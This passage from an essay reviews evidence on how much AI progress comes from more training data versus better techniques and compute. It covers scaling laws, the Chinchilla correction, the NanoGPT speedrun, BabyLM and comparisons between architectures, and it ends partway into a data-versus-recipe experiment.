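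They also looked at the errors one method still made after training on all the data. In 57 percent of the sampled errors, the sentence contained an informative word that wasn't in the training data, so more text might have helped. In another 42 percent, the nearby words and short phrases that the method used weren't enough to determine the answer. More text wouldn't have fixed those errors, because the method needed a different way of analyzing the sentence.

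The extra data also needed accurate labels. Banko and Brill had ten classifiers label new text and kept only the cases where all ten agreed. On *then* and *than*, accuracy rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent as they added 100 million of these words, then fell to 95.9 percent at 500 million. With correct labels for the whole billion words, accuracy reached 98.8 percent.

The next year, Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested the idea on an even simpler problem, estimating how often single words occur. With a billion words of text, many of their estimates settled on a stable value, but the estimates for some words never did. They concluded that researchers had to pay attention to the statistical model as well as the size of the collection.

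### Web text, photographs and a regular pattern

In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Google Research announced that it was publishing phrase counts from just over a trillion words of public web pages. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira used this collection in their 2009 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, to argue that researchers should stop looking for elegant theories of language and learn from very large amounts of data. They thought machine translation and speech recognition had progressed furthest because people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, so huge sets of examples already existed. They advised researchers to prefer plentiful unlabelled text to scarce labelled text, and to memorise many specific phrases rather than look for general rules.

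James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removed an unwanted object from a picture and filled the hole with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

The essay's main claim about language is harder to assess, because it compared simple models that had a lot of data with elaborate models that had less. Later language models are elaborate and have a lot of data, a combination missing from that comparison. Halevy and his co-authors were right to recommend learning from unlabelled web text, but they were mostly wrong about the technique. Language models learn from that text by building abstract internal representations, which Halevy and his co-authors expected to be hard to learn and to lose information.

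For images, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of adding training data, which the ImageNet contest had ruled out. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, they pointed out that networks had become far larger and chips far more powerful since 2012, while the largest standard training set had not grown. They trained a 101-layer residual network, the kind that had won the 2015 contest, on an internal Google collection of 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. They then adapted the network to other tasks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase gave roughly the same improvement, with no sign of levelling off at 300 million.

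The improvements were modest. On ImageNet, the network's top guess was right 77.5 percent of the time when it had trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 79.2 percent when it had first trained on the 300 million, a gain of 1.7 points from more than two hundred times as many images. Larger networks gained more from the extra images than smaller ones.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, once the training set was past a certain size, error fell as a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. They expected each curve to flatten eventually at a level of error that no model could remove. Because the curves are so regular, a laboratory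 can measure them on small models with little compute and then predict how a large model will perform.

### The first scaling laws for language models

A scaling law is a fitted formula for making this kind of prediction from model size, amount of data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) produced the first widely used set for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

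"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" isolated the effect of data by training one network on subsets of different sizes, with repeated passes over each subset until the loss on unseen text stopped falling. The results fitted L = (D*c* / D)^0.095, where L is the loss, D is the number of tokens in the subset, and D*c* is a fitted constant. Doubling the text therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94, a cut of about 6 percent. Doubling the number of parameters when text was plentiful cut the loss by about 5 percent.

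"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also calculated how best to divide a growing amount of compute between model size and training text. According to its formulas, most of the increase should go to bigger models. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. The paper states that "big models may be more important than big data."

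Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the advice was wrong and identified a likely reason. Training programs normally make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, so that the parameters can settle. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, whatever the length of training. A model's loss partway through a long schedule, while the adjustments are still large, is higher than it would have been if the schedule had been set to end there. These higher losses distorted the estimated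 trade-off between model size and the amount of training text. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also quite small.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size of the model. At each level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too little capacity and larger ones had seen too little text. As compute grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's formulas give a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's give an increase of about 3.2 times in both.

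They summarised the measurements in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the training penalty takes about twelve times as many tokens.

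Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes a total of C ≈ 6ND operations. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose a laboratory can use 10^19 operations to train a model. The best models in the DeepMind experiments were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N and C = 120N². N² is therefore about 8.3 × 10^16, which gives a model of about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.54 + 0.76 = 2.99. If the laboratory then gets ten times the compute, it can use the extra operations in several ways.

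| How the compute is spent | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 10^19 operations | 290 million | 5.8 billion | 2.99 |
| Ten times the parameters | 2.9 billion | 5.8 billion | 2.70 |
| Ten times the text | 290 million | 58 billion | 2.63 |
| About 3.2 times of each | 910 million | 18 billion | 2.61 |

The third row comes close to the fourth because the fitted formula puts the optimum somewhat above 20 tokens per parameter, a known weakness of the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed DeepMind's measurements, found that the formula disagreed with the other two methods in DeepMind's paper for estimating the best size. It also found the reported margins of error implausibly narrow. One ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. A new fit to the same measurements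 agreed with the other methods, changing the formula's constants but supporting the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion), on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens), using about the same compute. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

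Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser and stored its parameters at higher precision during training, and these two changes together lowered the loss in small tests. Its mixture of text sources was slightly different as well. These differences complicate the comparison, but they were minor next to the fourfold changes in model size and amount of training text.

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla on text from the same collection, which it already owned, so Chinchilla's improvement did not come from new data. When the company trained Gopher, it had the text for a better model and used about a fifth of it. It did not yet know how to divide its compute, and the next section counts the saving from learning this as a gain from technique.

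### What the floor means

Morris's argument for data rests on the claim that no training method can learn more than a dataset contains. The constant E looks like a measure of that limit. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect reader. People can finish a sentence in many ways, so nobody can always guess which one a writer chose. A loss of 1.69, the value of E, corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 18 percent, as a geometric average, while a loss of 2.99, the starting point in the table, corresponds to about 5 percent.

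E supports Morris only in a narrow sense, because it is specific to a kind of text and assumes an unlimited amount of it. With a finite collection, the lowest achievable loss is higher and depends partly on the technique. In the example above, an infinitely large model trained on only 5.8 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 2.45. The text penalty accounts for 0.76 of that, and a method that learned more from each token would reduce it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that mostly saw each text once, so it gives little indication of how much a model could learn from repeated reading.

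Nobody has measured E directly either. It is extrapolated from models whose loss is well above it, and the estimate changes with the fit. The replication got about 1.8. Kaplan and colleagues used formulas without a floor, noticed that two of them contradicted each other at very large scales, and guessed from the crossing point that the entropy might be about 1.7 per token. They warned that the scale of the crossing could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The two laboratories also split text into tokens differently, so the agreement between 1.7 and 1.69 is partly luck.

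Even an exact value would be a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues suggested imagining random characters added to the end of every training text. The loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove, yet a model could learn just as much from the rest of the text. The distance from the floor is what matters, and small differences in it can be important. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

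### What sets the slope

If the exponents in a scaling law depended only on the data, better techniques would bring a one-time gain and data would determine the long-run rate of progress. Hestness and colleagues found evidence for this. Improved models had lower error at every dataset size, but the slope of the error curve stayed about the same. The slope did differ between tasks such as translation and image classification. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

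Banko and Brill's curves suggest the opposite. They trained their methods on the same text, and the methods' ranking changed as the amount of text grew, which can't happen if all the curves have the same slope. More recently, Epoch AI has drawn attention to experiments in which the transformer's loss falls faster with compute than that of the LSTM, the older architecture that Morris thought might have served in its place. Kaplan and colleagues had already found a likely cause. Their LSTMs predicted words near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words, where there was more preceding text to use.

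Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their experiments on a collection of web pages and another of computer code, and found that model size and the amount of training text should still grow together. The slope could differ for code, because the best division of compute depends only on the ratio between α and β, and both could be different without changing that ratio. On theoretical grounds, they had expected both exponents to be closer to 0.5 than they measured, and they urged researchers to raise them with better models and training methods.

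The slope therefore depends on both the data and the technique. Hestness and colleagues probably found it constant because the models they compared were fairly similar. The constants in Hoffmann's formula describe transformers trained in a particular way, so the formula can predict the effect of adding text but not of changing the architecture. A developer can use it to decide whether to buy text or chips, but would have to fit a second formula to another technique before comparing either purchase with switching to that technique.

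### The case for compute

It is also hard to separate the effects of data and compute in these experiments, because the two grow together. Banko and Brill's learning curves, and most of those that followed, could equally well have been plotted against compute.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for compute in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He described a pattern that he thought had recurred for seventy years. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but then a more general method that can use more computation overtakes those programs. In chess that method was deep search, and in Go it was search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision,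 deep networks beat hand-designed features. Sutton argued that methods that can use more computation win in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that can use it without limit.

Sutton's essay credits compute, but it also argues for choosing certain techniques. A laboratory that ran a hand-written chess program on a faster computer would not get AlphaZero. Sutton mentions huge training sets only in passing, and Chinchilla shows why they deserve more attention. It outperformed Gopher with the same compute by training a smaller model on more data. Compute limits how much training a laboratory can do, and the scaling laws suggest that the result depends heavily on how the laboratory divides that compute between model size and data.

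The essay fits self-play programs such as AlphaZero best. For language models, the supply of written text is a separate limit.

### How much text is left

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of compute, and one with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on good text more than once. Their range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued.

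Developers have moved a long way towards that limit. In 2025 Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as were used for GPT-3. Training sets have grown partly because some developers now go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's rule minimises the cost of training, but a company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for each use, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

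The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the remaining text might help. Going from 300 billion tokens to 36 trillion cuts the text penalty from 0.25 to 0.07, and going to 300 trillion would cut it to about 0.04. These estimates extend far beyond the experiments, which stopped at about 500 billion tokens, and they don't account for different kinds of text, such as private documents or transcribed video. They also depend on a model learning as much from each token as DeepMind's did in 2022. A method that reached the same loss with half the text would help a laboratory short of text as much as doubling its supply.

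## Experiments that change the technique and keep the data

The ImageNet contest compared techniques on the same images because its organisers needed fair rules. Researchers have since run similar comparisons with language models to isolate the effect of technique. They train one model with an old technique and another with a new one on the same text, then calculate the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old technique would need to match the new one. Most of the changes they have tested save less than half the compute. A very few save far more, and their savings grow with the amount of compute used.

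In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain a published estimate that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They asked which techniques produced the gain and whether a small laboratory would have gained as much as a large one.

### One component at a time

They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text. Then they replaced one component at a time with an older or rival version, retuned the optimiser's step size, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That was the lowest loss every version could reach, but it is a poor one, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about half a percent.

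| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculation, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions in place of the original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function between layers, in place of GeLU | 1.17 |
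| A simpler formula for rescaling the signals | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the optimiser's steps | under 1.05 |

If the gains were independent, they would multiply. To check, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro transformer" with four components changed back to versions similar to those in the 2017 original. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

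They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car was designed around a different engine. Measuring the modern engine's value by swapping in the old one would give too high a figure. Developers also tune the parts of a modern recipe to one another, so removing one part hurts performance more than adding it originally helped. Multiplying together the gains that separate papers report for separate tricks would therefore overstate how much technique has improved.

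### Two ways of reading a text

Switching from the LSTM to the retro transformer accounted for about 6 of the 7.9 times. The two networks differ in how they use earlier words.

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, at most a few hundred numbers in these experiments. At each token, gates in the network set how much of the memory to erase, how much of the new token to write in, and how much of the memory to use for the next prediction. If a character's name appears once and matters again 500 words later, the memory has to retain it through 500 updates.

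A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. At each new token, it scores each record for relevance and averages their contents, weighted by those scores. This step, called attention, makes a name 500 words back as easy to reach as one five words back. But every token has to be compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, while the LSTM's work only doubles.

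Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, on the same text and with the same tuning effort. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the floor E, and fitted the rest to a power of the compute, C:

- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

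The gain grows with scale because the transformer's exponent, 0.093, is larger than the LSTM's, 0.067. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the transformer's compute grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067/0.093, or 0.72. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, nearly doubling each time the LSTM gets ten times the compute. In the measurements, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

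The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. The four component changes therefore saved a roughly constant fraction of compute across the sizes tested, and so did the switch to AdamW. Of the changes tested at several sizes, only replacing the LSTM had an effect that clearly depended on scale.

### How two techniques make 88 percent

The team then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the projected total gain over an LSTM is 3,360 times.

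| Source of the gain | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's proportions of parameters and text | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The three gains multiply, so there is no natural way to divide 3,360 itself among them. Their logarithms add, and on that scale the two large changes make up 3.12 of 3.53, or 88 percent. Measuring each share by removing one gain at a time would give shares that add up to far more than 100 percent. For example, removing the 2.6 reduces the total to about 1,300, which would give the small changes a 61 percent share.

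The team calculated the figure of 3.7 without training models to test it. They took Hoffmann's formula as correct, worked out the loss of a model that followed Kaplan's advice, and then worked out how much less compute a model with Chinchilla's proportions would need to match it. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. Switching to Chinchilla's proportions also doesn't strictly keep the data fixed, since a laboratory needs enough text to do it.

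Because the largest gain depends on scale, it is partly due to compute. At 10^16 operations, the team estimates a total gain of only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that hardware would have improved over ten years under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years. Small laboratories also had access to the transformer, but it helped them much less.

Scale-dependence also makes it hard to state a rate of progress. Suppose developers adopt a transformer with mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and then train it with more compute every year without changing the technique. The technique appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all after the first year when compared with an ordinary transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be half as efficient at every scale.

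That factor of two may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other sets of experiments in which mixture-of-experts saved more compute as scale grew, with estimated savings of 7 times at 10^22 operations and 20 times at 10^20. These estimates are inconsistent, but if either is roughly right, mixture-of-experts belongs with the two large techniques and the "everything else" row is too small. The essay also argues that more compute makes such techniques easier to find. A badly implemented early transformer might barely beat a well-tuned LSTM in a small experiment but would win easily in a large one.

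### Small models and a long extrapolation

The 3,360 is much less certain than the 7.9 because the largest training runs used roughly 10^17 operations, and the curves have to hold over another factor of about 100,000. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 percent narrower or wider, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share of the gain from the two large changes has been steadier. MIT FutureTech, the lab where most of the team works, gave 91 percent for the earlier version at a 2025 compute budget, and the two changes made up most of the gain in every case of the sensitivity test.

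The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, plain gradient descent had a reputation for being much worse than AdamW on transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the difference. Other features of the design favoured the LSTM. The networks trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which gave attention little chance to show its advantage on distant words. Counting operations also ignores that an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity and mattered a great deal in practice.

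Like the ImageNet contest, the experiments can't show any benefit from better data, because every model was trained and tested on text from the same collection. Loss is also a poor way to compare collections, because some are inherently harder to predict than others.

Gundlach and colleagues' total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. They list data selection as only one possible reason for the gap, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in their own exponents, and many small techniques that they didn't test. They also don't claim to have explained why models became more capable. Their measure leaves out training models to follow instructions, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and engineering that makes large runs possible without reducing the number of operations. The 22,000 estimate is based on loss, so even if their total had matched it, the match wouldn't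 have shown how much data contributed to performance on practical tasks.

### A race on fixed text

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, has produced a much longer record of small changes. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that trained a 124-million-parameter model, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, in about 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants try to reach the same loss, 3.28 on a collection of web pages called FineWeb, in less time on the same hardware. They can change the architecture, the optimiser and the code, but not the text.

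By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In June, a post by Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds. Progress was much faster early on. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at about 3 minutes in January 2025, so the speedup was about 15-fold in the first eight months and about 2-fold in the next fourteen.

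METR sorted the records, with the help of an AI model, by where the idea came from and how hard it was to think of. Techniques that contestants took directly from published papers or software libraries gave a speedup of 6.7 times, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and ideas invented for the race gave 1.6. Easy and moderately difficult changes together gave a speedup of about 21 times, out of a total of 31, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ideas. One of these was Muon, an optimiser since used to train large commercial models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.

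A 31-fold speedup from small changes seems to conflict with the 1.33-fold difference between the retro and modern transformers. Part of the gap arises because Karpathy's code reproduced a 2019 model, so the early records mostly came from adopting techniques published since then. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a follow-up by a member of the Gundlach team, spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6 times a year. For 2019 to 2023, where the two methods overlap, the speedrun still implies a gain of 6.8 times, while the earlier experiments imply only 2.9. The follow-up suggests that some of the tricks work only at the speedrun's scale, that contestants have tuned their code closely to its single target, and that the earlier experiments missed some real improvements. The last explanation counts against the view that small techniques hardly matter, since dozens of gains of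 a few percent each can add up to a lot without any one being a breakthrough.

Almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, while running operations faster contributed only a factor of about 1.1. The model's size is nearly fixed, so the contestants must have saved operations largely by training the model on less text to reach the target. These techniques substitute for data because they let a model learn more from each token.

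The race also has an optimiser track, in which contestants try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible while changing only the optimiser and a few settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 percent. An extensive search among small variations on a well-tuned recipe gained very little, at least in this narrow part of the recipe.

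Like the Gundlach experiments, the speedrun can't show how much better text helps, because its rules forbid changing to better text. The follow-up roughly estimates from the GPT-2 replications that better web text, in the same quantity, might have saved another factor of 2 to 4 over the period. It attributes larger savings to using text well, by training on each page once instead of about ten times and by choosing the right amount for the size of the model. The estimate depends on uncertain reports of how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and on scores from a single benchmark that the newer text may resemble.

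### A hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge tests techniques for training on very little text. Entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a person hears while growing up, or on 10 million words in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. Entrants may assemble their own collection instead, so only the quantity of text is strictly fixed. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition to ten times the size of the collection, because earlier winners had gained from training on it many more times. The fourth edition, in 2026, keeps the same limits (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026), and *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announced a new multilingual track.

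In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported that the most popular approach was to change the order of the training text, for example from simple to difficult. But the best results came from new architectures and training objectives. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks trained its model to fill in hidden words, concentrating on the words the model predicted worst.

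The scores allow a direct comparison between technique and quantity of text, because the organisers tested both tracks on the same language tasks.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture with standard training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

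The GPT-BERT figures are for its best variant in each track. GPT-BERT beat the standard GPT-2 model with a tenth of the text, so on this measure the change in technique helped more than a tenfold increase in data. Ten times the data still raised GPT-BERT's score by nearly 6 points. The organisers deliberately kept the GPT-2 baseline simple, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap.

GPT-BERT had won the previous year's competition, and no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat it. New techniques did bring progress, but in steps, with one strong idea unbeaten for at least a year. Charpentier and colleagues also found no strong relationship between compute and score in either track, though with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

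The organisers had hoped to test models by giving them examples in a prompt, as people do with large language models, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from a prompt. They cited earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. No technique in the competition has yet made up for the shortage of text.

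### Rivals to the transformer

If the transformer produced most of the gain from technique, it matters whether another architecture could have done the same. Morris thought one could have, and researchers have since tested several alternatives on equal or nearly equal data.

Image recognition has the longest history of such experiments. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into small patches and treats them like words. When both were trained on the same 300 million Google images, it needed two to four times less compute than residual networks to reach the same accuracy. Many researchers concluded that transformers made better use of large datasets. Others updated the convolutional design. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), the updated network did as well as or better than transformers of similar size when both were trained on the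 same larger release of ImageNet.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained a family of convolutional networks on about 4 billion of Google's labelled images. The best one used about 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips and, after further training on ImageNet, identified 90.3 percent of images correctly on its first guess. Two leading Vision Transformers had reached 90.2 and 90.3 percent after training on an earlier version of the collection, with about 3 billion images. The team estimated that those models had used the equivalent of 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for a sensibly designed model.

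"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" limits its conclusion to sensibly designed models, meaning those that can represent complicated patterns and train stably. Very deep networks did not meet this condition before the shortcuts of 2015, and the convolutional networks in the paper used a design from 2021. A decade of work on technique had therefore made the choice between convolution and attention fairly unimportant for classifying images, but an AlexNet with the same data and chips would probably not have come close to their accuracy.

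In language modelling, the transformer's strongest rivals are descendants of the LSTM, including state-space models such as Mamba. Like the LSTM, they carry forward a memory of fixed size, but their designers simplified the update so that a GPU can process many tokens at once during training, which an ordinary LSTM doesn't allow. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared one of them, the xLSTM, with a standard transformer in 672 training runs on the same filtered web text. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, far more than those of Gundlach and colleagues. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

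Beck and colleagues found that the reason is compute. They trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, long enough for attention to use up a good part of the budget. The xLSTM's memory update takes less compute, so the same budget can train a larger model. At the best settings, the two architectures had about the same loss at the same size. Several of the researchers work for the company that develops the xLSTM. They compared it with only one conventional transformer design, so other transformers might do better.

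Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found the LSTM falling further and further behind, but they deliberately used the plain LSTM that researchers had before 2017. The xLSTM arrived years after the transformer and has a similar layout, with memory layers where a transformer has attention layers. Together the results suggest that moving beyond the old LSTM mattered a great deal, and that the transformer was one of several ways to do it. Training runs can't show whether researchers would have found one of the others by 2020 without the transformer.

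Recent work has moved towards combining attention with recurrence. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced three of every four attention layers in an open 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers, which carry a running memory, and trained the new model in nearly the same way as the original. The hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens to reach the transformer's final loss and 49 percent fewer to match its score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

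Merrill and colleagues also fitted Hoffmann's formula to smaller models trained on identical data. With the same exponents for both architectures, the constant B, which sets the penalty for limited text, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent for text was 0.22, the hybrid's 12 percent smaller B gives it the same text penalty with about 1.8 times fewer tokens. The researchers project that the total saving in text grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The projection is uncertain because the margin of error for the difference in loss at 10^22 operations includes zero.

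Small artificial tasks show why combining attention with recurrence helps. When Merrill and colleagues gave the models short programs to follow, transformers failed to track a value that changed many times, while purely recurrent models failed to look up one item in a long list. The hybrid did both almost perfectly.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that recurrent layers are far slower than attention layers at learning to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back, and that much longer training is unlikely to close the gap. Average loss on ordinary text can hide this sort of weakness, because most words are predictable from the few before them. The paper predicts that hybrid models will need some attention layers until researchers find a better way for recurrent layers to remember.

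## Experiments that vary data and technique together

Forecasters usually estimate how much of the improvement in AI models came from extra compute and call the rest "algorithmic progress". In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this label is misleading because much of the rest comes from better data. He thought a model of GPT-4's size trained on the kind of text GPT-3 had, even with plenty of it, would have done much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. No company has a reason to release such a model, so outsiders credit the improvement to scale or clever methods.

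Millidge compared two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He described their architectures and training setups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributed almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and included vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in benchmarks. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

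The comparison doesn't hold compute constant, though. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so at the same model size Qwen3 would use about 18 times as much compute. Millidge believed that a developer using Llama 2's kind of text would need many orders of magnitude more compute to catch up, but he was judging from experience and acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence. To get some, he proposed taking a recipe and a corpus (a collection of training text) from both 2022 and 2025 and training every combination with the same compute. He strongly expected the corpora to matter more than the recipes.

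### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author, Han, reported an experiment of this kind on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published training recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differed in the optimiser, positional encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule, among other things. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which its makers selected from crawls of the whole web using a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

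Patel and Han trained the combinations with five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and text for each combination. They used the same tokenizer throughout and tuned the learning rate. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss. They measured a corpus's compute-equivalent gain as how much less compute a model needed with it to reach the score that the old corpus gave at 10^19 operations, and calculated a recipe's gain in the same way.

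| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| New recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
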